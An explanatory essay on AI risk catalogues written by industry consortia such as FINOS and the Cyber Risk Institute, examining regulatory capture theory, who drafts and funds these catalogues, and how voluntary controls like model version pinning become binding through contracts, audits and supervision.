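# AI risk standards written by industry consortia, and the risk of capture

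## What AI risk catalogues are and what counts as capture

An AI risk catalogue is a structured list of things that can go wrong with AI systems, usually with a recommended control for each. Banks, AI developers and technology vendors write many of these catalogues together and publish them for anyone to use. Following a catalogue is voluntary when it is published, but a buyer may later write it into a contract, an auditor may check against it, or a legislature may refer to it in a statute. Companies that had no part in the drafting then have to comply. This creates a risk of capture, in which an industry that writes its own rules steers them towards its own interests and away from the public's.

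### One entry from a catalogue

The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), a membership body of banks and technology firms, publishes the *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a catalogue for financial companies that use generative AI. It reached its third version on 26 October 2026. One of its operational risks, RI-05, concerns a bank that builds a service on another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt to their own uses. The supplier retrains the model, or edits the hidden instructions that set its tone and safety behaviour, without telling the bank. Customers then get different answers to the same questions. According to the full entry, *Foundation Model Versioning*, staff cannot reproduce a past output for an auditor, connected systems may break, and the update may introduce new biases or security holes.

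The matching control is "pinning", which means the bank stays on one fixed version of the model until it has tested the next. FINOS's *AI Model Version Pinning* sets out what the bank should ask for in its supplier contracts, including advance notice of new versions, release notes that cover training data and known issues, and a way to select a version explicitly. The supplier should not force an update on a live system. Bank staff test each new version for performance, bias and security before they approve it, keep a plan for going back to the old one, and log which version produced each decision.

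For an AI vendor, the same text is a list of customer demands. The vendor has to number and document its versions, and keep an old one available for a reasonable period while the bank prepares to move. This costs money because, according to the risk entry, running several versions at once strains infrastructure. A large developer can probably absorb the cost more easily than a small one.

A control objective is narrower than advice. It states what an organisation should achieve to manage a risk, in words that an auditor can check. The objective here would be that live systems run only model versions that the bank has approved. In a separate catalogue of cloud controls, FINOS reduces this to a yes-or-no test that someone can carry out by reading the code: an application that calls a foundation model in production "MUST specify an explicit version identifier".

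### Who writes these documents, and what kind of document each is

FINOS is an industry consortium, meaning a membership body that is funded mainly by companies and writes shared rules or guidance for its field. Banking Dive reported that FINOS set up its AI working group in April 2024, after a Citi-led project on common controls for cloud computing. A formal standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, is a recognised organisation that adopts standards by consensus under published procedures. Companies send people to both kinds of body, but the two differ in their procedures and recognition.

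People in the field use "standard" and "framework" loosely, and a buyer who confuses them can lose money. A standard contains requirements that an organisation either meets or does not. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI work. A framework organises risks and practices and lets the user choose among them. NIST AI 600-1, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers twelve categories of generative AI risk, and no company can pass or fail it. A certification is an outside assessor's finding that a particular organisation met a particular standard at the time of the assessment. A law binds people whether or not they agreed to it, and the state enforces it.

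A vendor that calls itself "aligned" with a framework has promised less than one that holds a certificate. A certificate does not establish whether the vendor obeys the law unless a statute links the two, as EU law does through harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the European Commission's request. These categories can overlap. FINOS calls its catalogue a framework, but it links the steps of the pinning control to numbered clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, so a bank can reuse the same records in an ISO audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) give auditors procedures for checking companies that train and distribute models against the Alliance's own list of controls, which brings that list close to being a test a company can fail.

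### The case for private rule-writing

Defenders of private rules argue first that industry knows more and can act faster than government. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that traditional regulators and standards processes are unlikely to adapt quickly enough to advanced AI. His best example is that lawmakers in several places wrote rules for models above some measurable size or cost. Developers then began to get large gains from extra training after the main training run, and many of those thresholds would have missed the resulting "reasoning" models, although they were plainly at the frontier. Ball also points out that developers adjust their models almost weekly, a pace that a working group of engineers might match but a legislature cannot.

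Ball's remedy is a set of competing private bodies. Developers could opt in to oversight by one of these bodies, which would certify that they meet a heightened standard of care. In return, they would be protected from tort liability (the duty to pay for harm done to others) when customers misuse their models. Competition between the bodies would test different approaches to cost, technical standards and checking compliance.

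Consortium drafting also saves public money. Members cover it through fees and their employees' time, so taxpayers get a usable document without paying for it to be written. But a public authority that wants to rely on the document has to pay people who can read it critically, and the companies will recover their own costs from customers.

The argument from knowledge is a good one, and the pinning entry supports it, because a legislator would not have thought of the hidden instructions. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, agrees that lawmakers cannot gather the detailed, shifting information that fine-grained technology rules need. But he wants courts to apply general law instead, such as the rules on fraud and negligence. He expects large technology companies to shape any detailed rules meant to constrain them, because a few firms gain a great deal from a favourable rule while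 everyone else loses a little. There is no obvious reason this would change when a consortium drafts the rules instead of a legislature. The problem may be worse in a consortium, since the people with the expertise also have a stake in the rules and the public is not watching. Karthik Ramanna, who studies the politics of accounting rules, calls this situation a thin political market.

Ball's proposal addresses this by having the government authorise and oversee the private bodies. Ordinary consortia lack this safeguard. FINOS, for example, needs no government authorisation to publish a catalogue, so Ball's argument supports consortium catalogues only where a public authority oversees the consortium.

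### What capture means

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known version of the idea in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He claimed that industries, "as a rule", acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese set out his reasoning in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. The state can coerce in ways no firm can, and firms can use that power to obtain subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and fixed prices. Established firms usually prefer barriers to subsidies, because newcomers would share a subsidy. Voters could punish politicians who grant these benefits, but each voter loses too little to bother finding out about them.

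Stigler's evidence was much weaker than his claim. He found, for instance, that American states with shorter railroad hauls set stricter weight limits on trucks, and he inferred that railroads were fending off competitors where trucks threatened them most. But thinly populated states may simply have longer hauls and emptier roads, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people. The same numbers fit a story about public safety. (Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.)

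Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to the whole habit of working out a rule's purpose from who gains by it. They define capture as the result or process by which regulation, as written or as applied, repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should show three things:

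- a benchmark, meaning an account of the public interest definite enough that someone else could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in the rule away from that benchmark and towards what the industry wants;
- intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither a motive nor a benefit is enough to prove that an industry captured its regulator. An industry can gain from a rule because the regulator made a mistake, by coincidence, or because the rule is good for everybody. Carpenter and Moss apply this reasoning to a famous letter. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new railroad commission, because the commission would eventually adopt the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it proves only that one observer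 with a stake in the outcome predicted capture.

Their account also makes capture a matter of degree. In weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the value of a rule, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. Stigler had in mind incumbents who use regulation to shut out rivals, but capture can also loosen rules. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, firms get a rule or its enforcement made weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. This seems the more likely danger for AI catalogues, since a consortium can leave a costly requirement off its list without outsiders ever learning that a member proposed it.

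### Applying the test to a catalogue

The version-pinning entry shows how the test works. Banks helped write it and gain from it, because it gives them a list of things to demand from suppliers. If the benchmark is that a bank's customers should deal with systems that somebody has tested, the entry serves customers too, and the first sign of a shift away from the public interest is missing. The answer could change if the benchmark is that borrowers have a right to know when the model that assesses them has changed, which would require more than pinning provides.

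The choice of benchmark therefore matters a great deal, and a private catalogue has no obvious one. In ProMarket, Carpenter proposes statutes as one possible benchmark, under which the public interest is what the legislature enacted and the courts upheld. But no legislature commissioned the FINOS catalogue. A critic can borrow a benchmark from the laws to which FINOS maps its controls, such as the EU AI Act, or argue for one directly from the interests of the people the AI system affects. Either benchmark is legitimate as long as the critic states it.

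Strictly speaking, capture happens to regulation, so a one-sided catalogue that everyone is free to ignore is only bad advice. It becomes capture when it gains the force of a rule, or when a government requires less because the catalogue exists.

A committee full of company employees does not meet the test. Their presence shows that the industry had an opportunity, and perhaps a motive, but it does not supply the benchmark or show that the text moved and who moved it. The members may also want different things. Banks would like old model versions to stay available for years, but the vendors on the committee would have to pay for that. Better evidence would be a sequence of drafts in which a strict requirement disappears after a vendor objects, with no technical reason on record.

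Such evidence is rare, and Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may miss real cases. Misses are more likely when a consortium keeps its drafts and minutes private. But the standard applies to people who allege capture. A buyer who finds that only vendors wrote a list of vendors' duties can decline to rely on it, or ask for more, without proving capture.

### How companies exert influence

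Industry can influence rule-writers in several ways. The most visible is lobbying, in which company representatives meet officials, testify, and argue for a text. Companies can also control what rule-writers know. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses "information capture" for cases in which well-resourced participants gain control over a decision through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. Others use the term more widely, to include withholding facts and deciding which problems get discussed. Cultural capture can develop without any pressure, as officials move in the same circles as company staff, come to admire industry experts, and begin to see problems as the industry does. Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to cultural capture as to the other forms, so a change in the intellectual climate counts only if firms set out to produce it and it left the public worse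 off.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues made an early attempt to find out which of these matter in AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Most were with Americans, who were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and four were in the EU and the UK. None of the interviewees worked for a general-purpose AI developer at the time. Each picked from a table of possible channels of influence the ones they thought mattered most at that point.

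| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions get attention) | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence through research funding and computing resources) | 10 |
| Information management (withholding or selecting facts) | 9 |
| Status (deference to industry experts and executives) | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

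Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. Several of their examples of agenda-setting apply directly to catalogues. Companies promote default standards and publish their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for official rules. They choose the metrics for harm. They also move the discussion into technical detail, where, a former congressional staffer said, an outsider is like someone arguing with the military about its own statistics. Interviewees also discussed standards bodies, to which industry can send more people and money. One suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing the work.

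The numbers show how many interviews raised a channel as important. They don't measure how often that channel changed a rule. Wei and colleagues did not sample at random, and they interviewed people before any general-purpose AI regulation was in force in the US, the UK or the EU.

Two later studies use larger bodies of text. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. They found 249 instances. One of the most common patterns was "narrative capture", such as the claim that "regulation stifles innovation", which is consistent with the interviews, where agenda-setting ranked high. Another was evading existing laws on antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour, or interpreting them contentiously, which barely appears in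 the earlier ranking. News articles over-represent what journalists find worth reporting, and an instance of a pattern falls far short of meeting the three-part test.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were burying officials in technical material. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This narrows Wagner's worry but does not dispose of it, because the study measures what people submitted, not what regulators did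 with it, and public comment is about the most open channel there is. A consortium's drafting group meets earlier and with fewer people, and nobody has produced a comparable count of the evidence that goes into one.

### Questions for someone deciding whether to rely on a catalogue

Anyone deciding about a particular catalogue can rarely wait for proof of capture, but can start with more modest questions. Who drafted it, who paid them, and do those people have to carry out the controls or only demand them of others? Can a company still refuse it, or have contracts, auditors and supervisors already made that difficult? Which harms does it leave out, and who suffers them? When a requirement got weaker between drafts, who asked for the change, and what reason did they give? If a government relies on the text, does anyone in the public sector have the knowledge and authority to change it?

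How much capture matters depends on who is using the catalogue. A bank that buys a model can accept a catalogue that favours banks, provided it covers the bank's own risks. A legislator who wants to offer a safe harbour, which protects companies from liability if they follow a named standard, has to consider the people whose risks the standard omits, because they may also lose their claim in court.

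## Finding out who wrote a catalogue and who paid

An outsider can usually find out who wrote a catalogue, and who paid for it, from public documents. These include tax filings, charters, membership pages and, for a catalogue kept in an online repository, the record of every edit. It helps to ask six questions in this order:

1. What is the body's legal form? Under US tax law a charity (section 501(c)(3)) must serve the public, while a business league (section 501(c)(6)) promotes the common interests of an industry.
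2. Who funds it? Membership pages often give prices. The tax return of a US non-profit is public, but it generally gives total income and not what each member paid.
3. Who may vote? There are often two votes to look for, one over the text and another over the budget and priorities.
4. Who drafted the first text? Those people chose the scope and the headings, and later contributors mostly work within them.
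5. Who could comment, and at what stage?
6. Who sells services based on the result, such as audits, training, software or advice?

### Five bodies compared

The table applies these questions to FINOS and four other bodies. The Cyber Risk Institute is a coalition of financial institutions and trade associations that publishes a framework for managing AI risk in finance. The Frontier Model Forum is a group of leading AI developers that publishes reports on testing and safety practice. MLCommons, best known for speed tests of AI hardware, also runs AILuminate, a chatbot safety test whose first release, in December 2024, covered twelve kinds of hazard. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a volunteer community that publishes a top-ten list of security risks in applications built on language models.

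| Body | Legal form and funding | Who votes | Who drafted | Who could comment | Who sells related services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FINOS | Non-profit within the Linux Foundation; members' fees | Maintainers on the text; a board of paying members on AI priorities | A group led by Citi, Morgan Stanley and two consultancies | Members at first; anyone since October 2024 | Consultancies and technology vendors |
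| Cyber Risk Institute | Not-for-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations | An industry oversight group supervised the work | Financial companies, with KPMG as a "key contributor" | More than 100 financial entities, plus public agencies | KPMG |
| Frontier Model Forum | Business league; members' fees | A board of members' representatives | Forum staff and member companies | Advisers from academia and civil society | Members sell the models that the reports cover |
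| MLCommons | Non-profit; mainly members' fees | A working group, by consensus, under a board | AI companies and academics | Anyone who joined the working group | Members sell models that the test grades |
| OWASP | Charity; sponsors, events and individual members' fees | Individual members elect the board; contributors vote on entries | Volunteers, many from security companies | Anyone | Security vendors and consultants |

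The Frontier Model Forum is the simplest case. AI developers founded it in 2023, pay for it and fill its operating board. The Forum's *Advancing frontier AI safety and security* names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as the founders, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members must develop frontier models, which the Forum defines as models that outperform all others that have been widely deployed for at least a year. Customers and critics have no such models, so they can advise the Forum but not join it.

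The Forum says it does not lobby, which is a real restriction because the law allows business leagues to do so. But its mission includes supporting the development of standards, and a company that supplies the first draft of a standard may not need to lobby. The Forum describes its report on testing for dangerous capabilities as a snapshot of current industry practice. A regulator can use the report as evidence of what developers do, but that doesn't settle whether they do enough, and the same companies have a large stake in how that question is answered.

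MLCommons and OWASP let more people take part. When MLCommons set up its AI safety working group in October 2023, the first participants included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with academics from Stanford and elsewhere. So developers helped choose the hazards their own models would be graded on. MLCommons keeps some test questions secret to stop developers from training on them, which protects the scores but doesn't affect the choice of hazards.

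OWASP is a charity, and its volunteers proposed 43 vulnerabilities for the first list in 2023 and chose ten by vote. This makes it hard for one company to get its preferred entry onto the list. But the project's leader, Steve Wilson, was then chief product officer of Contrast Security, which sells application security software. People from such companies have the knowledge and a reason to volunteer, so a reader can learn less from OWASP's charitable status about who wrote the text than about who owns it.

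### How an entry gets into the FINOS framework

FINOS has more than 100 members, including large banks and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Fortune (2024) reported that Citi, Morgan Stanley and two consultancies, Scott Logic and ControlPlane, led the AI group when it started, with the data and AI company Databricks as executive sponsor. The framework became a separate project about a year later. *New Project Announcement* (Eberhardt, 2025) listed its five maintainers, who decide what goes into the text. One came from each of the four organisations that had led the AI group, and the fifth came from NatWest, another large bank. The lead maintainer, Colin Eberhardt, is Scott Logic's chief technology officer. No maintainer came from an AI developer, a small bank or a consumer group.

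A new risk entry usually starts as an "issue", a public note that anyone can post on the project's page on GitHub, a website where people write software and documents together. The contributor or someone else then writes the text and submits it as a "pull request", which shows which lines would change. People discuss it online and in regular meetings, and FINOS posts the agendas and notes on GitHub. Under FINOS's default rules, the maintainers make the final decision, by consensus if possible and otherwise by vote. One of them then merges the approved edit into the published text.

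Contributors must also sign off each edit. According to FINOS's *Contribution Requirements*, projects by default use a Developer Certificate of Origin, in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit the material. This protects FINOS against copyright claims, but it doesn't require contributors to declare their interests. A contributor can sign it truthfully while working for a company that would profit from the edit.

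Anyone can contribute to existing FINOS projects, including the framework, and a person who contributes a lot can become a maintainer by nomination. Only members may propose new projects, though, and members also control the money. In June 2026 FINOS set up an AI Fund to direct all its AI work. Premier membership costs $100,000 a year and comes with a seat on the fund's governing board, according to FINOS. The founding members are Morgan Stanley, NatWest, the Royal Bank of Canada and DTCC, which clears and settles US securities trades. The board decides what the fund's paid researchers and developers work on, and non-members have no vote in those decisions.

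FINOS often calls itself neutral. It responded to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by asking the Board to encourage financial institutions to adopt risk lists "maintained by neutral open-source consortia". Yet when FINOS launched the fund, Johnna Powell of DTCC described the framework as "made by FSIs, for FSIs", meaning financial services institutions. Both descriptions can be true if "neutral" means FINOS doesn't favour one vendor or bank over another. A regulator also needs to know whether FINOS is neutral between banks and their customers, who have no seat.

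There is some evidence that authorship affected the content. In a GitHub issue headed *Proposal*, a contributor who had led strategy work at a large bank in an emerging market argued that version 2 assumes capacities most of the world's regulated financial institutions lack, such as a model-risk team, in-house machine-learning engineers and lawyers who follow several frameworks at once. They suggested sorting the controls by the effort they need and picking about twelve for small institutions to start with.

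This is one person's view, but a comparison with the Cyber Risk Institute supports it. Community banks and credit unions took part in the Institute's work, and its framework has stages, rising from 21 control objectives for companies that barely use AI to 230 for those that use it throughout. The stages depend on how much a company uses AI, not how many staff it has, so a small bank that relies heavily on a supplier's model could still face a long list. The drafts and minutes would show whether small institutions asked for the stages or the drafters simply thought them sensible.

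### Why the published risk counts differ

For version 2 of its framework, in November 2025, FINOS (2025) gave a total of 46 risks and controls. Version 3, the current one, lists 24 risks, not counting controls. A buyer comparing announcements could easily miss this difference and conclude that the framework lost almost half its risks in a year.

The other figures mostly fit once risks and controls are counted separately. Eberhardt (2025), in *AI Governance Framework v1 Released*, counted 34 risks and controls together in June 2025. Version 2 added six pairs, each with one risk and one control, which brings the total to 46. If version 1 had as many risks as controls, it had 17 risks and version 2 had 23, which is also the number in the GitHub proposal. FINOS (2026) divides the current 24 risks into eleven operational, ten security and three regulatory. The additional risk is apparently RI-30,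 on malicious plug-ins for AI agents, since version 2 added RI-24 to RI-29. The highest risk number doesn't show the total because the numbering has gaps.

| Release | Published figures | Most likely number of risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft, October 2024 | 15 risks and 15 controls, or 14 and 16 | 14 or 15 |
| Version 1, June 2025 | 34 in total; 18 risk categories and 17 controls; 30 in total | 17 |
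| Version 2, November 2025 | 46 in total | 23 |
| Version 3, October 2026 | 24 risks | 24 |

Two of FINOS's totals for version 1 differ from Eberhardt's. In its launch announcement, FINOS (2025) gave 18 risk categories and 17 controls, one more than Eberhardt's total, perhaps because somebody grouped the entries differently. Five months later, FINOS gave the total for version 1 as 30. That number matches the first draft of October 2024, for which FINOS (2024) announced 15 risks and 15 controls. Banking Dive counted 14 risks and 16 controls in the same draft, which also makes 30. FINOS most likely used the draft's total by mistake in the later announcement.

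None of these discrepancies suggests bad faith, but they matter to anyone who cites the framework in a contract or a policy. The safe practice is to name the version, the date and the individual entries, and to do the same when citing OWASP. In version 3 of the FINOS framework, some entries link to OWASP's 2026 list, where LLM03 is "Excessive Agency", meaning an AI system with more power to act than it needs. The entry on plug-ins links to the 2025 list, where LLM03 is "Supply Chain" and excessive agency is LLM06. A supplier that promises to deal with "OWASP LLM03" could therefore mean either risk.

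### KPMG and the Cyber Risk Institute

Advisers who help write a free catalogue can earn money from it afterwards. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, published a guide to the Cyber Risk Institute's framework, *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), which ends with a page advertising the firm's services. Under the heading "Work with authors behind the Framework", KPMG calls itself a key contributor and offers clients its first-hand understanding of how the framework should work.

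The services follow the guide's own plan for adopting the framework almost step by step:

- The plan begins with a working group drawn from several departments, and KPMG helps to form one.
- The company then fills in a questionnaire to find its stage of AI adoption. KPMG will do this assessment.
- Next it compares its practices with the control objectives that apply at that stage, and KPMG offers to find the gaps.
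- Finally it draws up a plan to close them. KPMG will help to write the plan, then design and install the controls.

A companion document to the framework gives five example controls for each of the 230 objectives, or 1,150 in all, with examples of the evidence that would show they work. A longer framework means more hours of advice to sell, so KPMG had a reason to prefer a long one. But the length could be explained by the many legal duties of large banks and by the existing NIST structure, which the drafters were filling in, generally with three to five objectives under each subcategory. To tell whether KPMG made the framework longer, a reader would need a draft from before KPMG joined, or an opinion on each objective from auditors who sell no advice on the framework.

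KPMG also warns that it may not be able to provide some of the services to companies whose accounts it audits. Such limits protect the independence of financial audits. They do not apply to a bank that KPMG does not audit, so KPMG could help to write the framework, assess the bank against it and then charge the bank for fixing the problems it found. A bank that wants an independent assessment should probably get it from somebody else.

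In KPMG's favour, it discloses its role, and anyone can download the framework for free and apply it without an adviser. Auditors also know what an audit can check, which helps when writing control objectives. A buyer loses little by accepting KPMG's help with the wording. The conflict of interest is more serious when KPMG's opinion is the only evidence that a bank needs all 230 objectives.

Similar interests exist around FINOS. ControlPlane, which employed one of the five original maintainers, helped create a training course on the framework, with priority for members. *2 Weeks Out* (Borella, 2026) valued the course at £1,000. FINOS welcomed Nvidia as a new member on the day it released the first draft. Nvidia supplies software for keeping chatbots within set limits. The AI Fund plans to support certification of products for use in finance. If that happens, some FINOS members will have written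 the controls, will sell products that need the certificate, and will sit on the board that pays for the certification work.

### How the check goes wrong

Consultants are the hardest contributors to classify, because the public record gives their employer but not their clients. Finadium's *Big banks and big tech team up for AI common controls* lists Scott Logic and ControlPlane among the consultants and vendors that support a related FINOS project on AI controls. Banks such as Citi and Morgan Stanley also take part, as do Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. If a consultant softens an entry on what cloud providers owe their customers, the client could be a bank, a cloud provider, both, or nobody. Counting the consultant as independent would understate the industry's role, and treating them as a bank's representative would be a guess, so it is better to ask who paid for the hours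 and, if no answer comes, to record the interest as unknown.

Open repositories can also look more open than they are. A project dashboard for the FINOS framework shows contributors from 45 companies and 13 active maintainers who can merge edits, up from five, which is a good sign. But the number of companies would be the same if one of them had written nine-tenths of the text and the other 44 had each corrected a typing error. A more useful count would cover only accepted changes to risk entries, sorted by the contributor's employer and by who approved them. Even this takes some research, since people change jobs and many use personal email addresses, as the person who wrote the proposal for small institutions did. That person's case also shows the limits of open participation. Anyone may join the meetings, which were weekly by version 1, but a credit union with two compliance staff will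 rarely have someone to send.

Outsiders may also get to comment on a catalogue only after members have set its scope. FINOS published its first draft after what it called "months of members-only collaboration". By then the group had limited the scope to internal uses of ready-made generative AI tools, and the project's introduction said that it would not tackle responsible or ethical AI "head on", but only where practical cases raised it. Outsiders could comment from October 2024. FINOS later added AI agents in version 2, but a latecomer still has to persuade the maintainers to change a structure that early members only had to agree among themselves.

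An early structure can also restrain an industry if a public body built it. The upper levels of the Cyber Risk Institute's framework come from NIST, which developed them through public drafts and workshops, and financial companies wrote the control objectives beneath them. The companies could write a weak objective or leave one out, but a missing subject would be easy to spot against NIST's list. When a consortium reports hundreds of public comments, a reader should find out when the drafters settled the headings and who had joined by then, because comments that arrived later count for less.

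## Tracing how a voluntary catalogue becomes binding

Most of the people who make a catalogue binding, such as a bank's purchasing staff and auditors who want proof, did not help write it. Each may have a good reason to use it, and it can become binding without any of them deciding that the whole industry should obey it.

The table lists the usual steps, though a catalogue can skip some or go through them in a different order. Flow-down means using contracts to pass a buyer's obligations to its suppliers and to their suppliers.

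| Step | Who can refuse | What refusal costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publication | Anyone | Nothing |
| Official endorsement | Anyone | Time spent explaining a different approach |
| Supplier questionnaire | A supplier that the buyer cannot easily replace | Possibly the sale |
| Contract clause | Either side, until it signs | The sale before signing; damages or termination after |
| Flow-down | A large subcontractor | Little for the subcontractor, more for the company in the middle |
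| Audit evidence | A company that never adopted the catalogue | A bad report, which customers may see |
| Examiner's expectation | A bank with good controls of its own | Criticism and extra work; in serious cases, enforcement |
| Reasonable care in court | A defendant who can show adequate care by other means | Legal costs, and damages if the argument fails |

The Cyber Risk Institute's framework for financial companies is a good case to follow through these steps because it has official backing and is recent enough that people are still deciding how to use it.

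### What the Treasury said and what lawyers predicted

The US Treasury released the framework, which has 230 control objectives, on 19 February 2026, along with a glossary of AI terms. In the announcement, *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, the acting deputy secretary, Derek Theurer, calls them "practical resources that institutions can use". The announcement describes the framework as "scalable and flexible", does not require institutions to adopt it, and does not mention examinations or supplier contracts. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) also states that the framework is not mandatory.

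The Treasury still expected regulators to take an interest. It described the publications as tools for "financial institutions, regulators, and technology providers", and it hoped that shared terms would make supervision more consistent. Its earlier announcement, *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI*, named federal and state regulators as partners. A bank could reasonably conclude that its examiner would know the framework, even though nobody had told the examiner to apply it.

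Law firms and consultancies made stronger claims. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published five days after the release, called the framework a "remediation blueprint" for an industry that regulators examine. The firm wrote that state regulators look to such guidance to learn about emerging best practices, and that many of the controls match evidence "expected to withstand audit and supervisory review". FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* warned that a company's place on the framework's scale of AI adoption would affect its exposure to regulators and lawsuits. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* more cautiously described guidance that institutions "can potentially implement".

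These are forecasts from companies that sell advice. Lowenstein Sandler was writing five days after the release, so it is unlikely to have seen an examiner use the framework. But such forecasts can help make themselves true. If enough lawyers tell banks to prepare for examiners with the 230 objectives, examiners will regularly see banks that have done so, and a bank that hasn't will look unusual.

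FINOS sought a broader endorsement in its response to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies. It argued that when each bank turns general principles into its own controls, banks duplicate costs and outsiders cannot compare the results. It asked the Board to recognise open, machine-readable control libraries as a legitimate way to carry out the Board's practices on AI, and cited its own framework as one of its examples.

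The Board cannot bind a bank, because its recommendations take effect only when national authorities act on them. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) still advises that multinational companies can use the Board's practices as a common global baseline and start comparing their governance with them now. Recognition by the Board would make FINOS's detailed controls an accepted way to meet that baseline. A bank could still use different controls, but it would probably have to show that they were as good, while a FINOS user could point to the Board's recognition. FINOS is right that duplicated work is expensive, but its members would benefit first from the saving, and the Board would need its own way of checking that the library protects customers.

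### From a questionnaire to a contract

Before a bank buys an AI service, its risk staff usually send the supplier a list of questions and ask for documents to support the answers. Writing such a list takes time, and using a published catalogue saves much of it. Some industry guidance includes a ready-made questionnaire. For example, the International Trade and Forfaiting Association, which represents companies in trade finance, attached a technology questionnaire and an overview of AI vendor requirements to its guidelines for banks and their vendors. ITFA (2025) presents the guidelines as a common framework for both sides.

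Banks can start this step before a catalogue is finished. According to American Banker's *Banker-led group shares advice on gen AI's hallucinations, other risks*, a team at Morgan Stanley found the FINOS catalogue useful as "a set of requirements" while it was still a draft. Madhu Coimbatore, who led the team, suggested that banks could use it as a baseline instead of starting from scratch. Morgan Stanley had helped lead the drafting, so it knew the text well and had reason to praise it. The example is not a signed contract, but it shows that a bank can turn a draft into requirements before any regulator or auditor has acted. If the bank then passes those requirements on to a supplier, the supplier gains little by objecting that the text is unfinished.

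Whether the supplier can refuse depends mainly on its size and the bank's. A start-up that wants a large bank as its first customer will answer every question. A small bank has little leverage when it buys from one of the few companies that run core account systems. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that supervises national banks, has acknowledged that mergers among these providers weaken community banks' bargaining power and can leave them with burdensome contract terms. So the same control objective can be compulsory for a start-up, while a credit union may be unable to get a dominant supplier to meet it.

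The American Bankers Association asked the OCC to support and help develop consensus-based standards for checking suppliers, ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. Common standards would help small banks, because a large provider would find it harder to dismiss a demand that every customer made. They would also give whoever wrote them some control over which suppliers could enter the market. The OCC's participation would reduce that danger if its staff had the time and knowledge to challenge the drafts.

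A catalogue has its clearest legal effect once it is part of a contract. Suppose a bank wants a supplier to make a promise about version pinning. The bank's lawyers could copy the control's wording into the contract or cite the entry and the catalogue version, either of which fixes the supplier's obligations. If they instead require the supplier to follow the catalogue "as amended from time to time", every later edit by the consortium changes those obligations. A supplier that accepted such a clause for the whole FINOS framework in July 2025 would have been bound by version 2's six new controls that November, without signing anything else.

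After signing, the supplier can no longer defend itself by saying that the catalogue is voluntary. A court can enforce the supplier's promise whether or not a regulator has endorsed the text. The supplier should therefore check the amendment clause at least as carefully as the list of controls.

### Passing the duty down the supply chain

Most suppliers of AI services depend on other suppliers. A software company might sell a bank a tool for summarising loan files, run it on rented cloud servers, and use a foundation model from a large developer. If the software company promises the bank that the model version will stay fixed for twelve months, it needs the same promise from the developer. The developer may have thousands of customers and a standard contract under which it retires old versions after six months, so it loses almost nothing by refusing to change that contract. The software company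 then has to give up the sale, persuade the bank to accept less, or sign a promise it may not be able to keep.

The framework's intended users include banks and their outside providers. However, the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) reports that banks want clearer limits on their responsibility to supervise "Nth-party" relationships, meaning their suppliers' suppliers. It also includes the complaint that examiners apply the federal guidance on third parties inconsistently.

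Banks have an interest in a narrower duty, so their complaint needs checking against examiners' accounts. If it is accurate, it helps explain why supplier questionnaires grow. A bank that cannot predict what its next examiner will want has a reason to collect more documents than the guidance requires, and it can draw its requests from a list of 230 objectives. Much of the extra work falls on the supplier.

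### Audit evidence

When a bank adopts the Cyber Risk Institute's framework in its own policy, its internal auditors can ask for proof that staff have met each objective for the bank's stage of AI adoption. A missing document then counts as an audit finding. Because the bank chose the policy, it cannot easily argue that the framework was optional.

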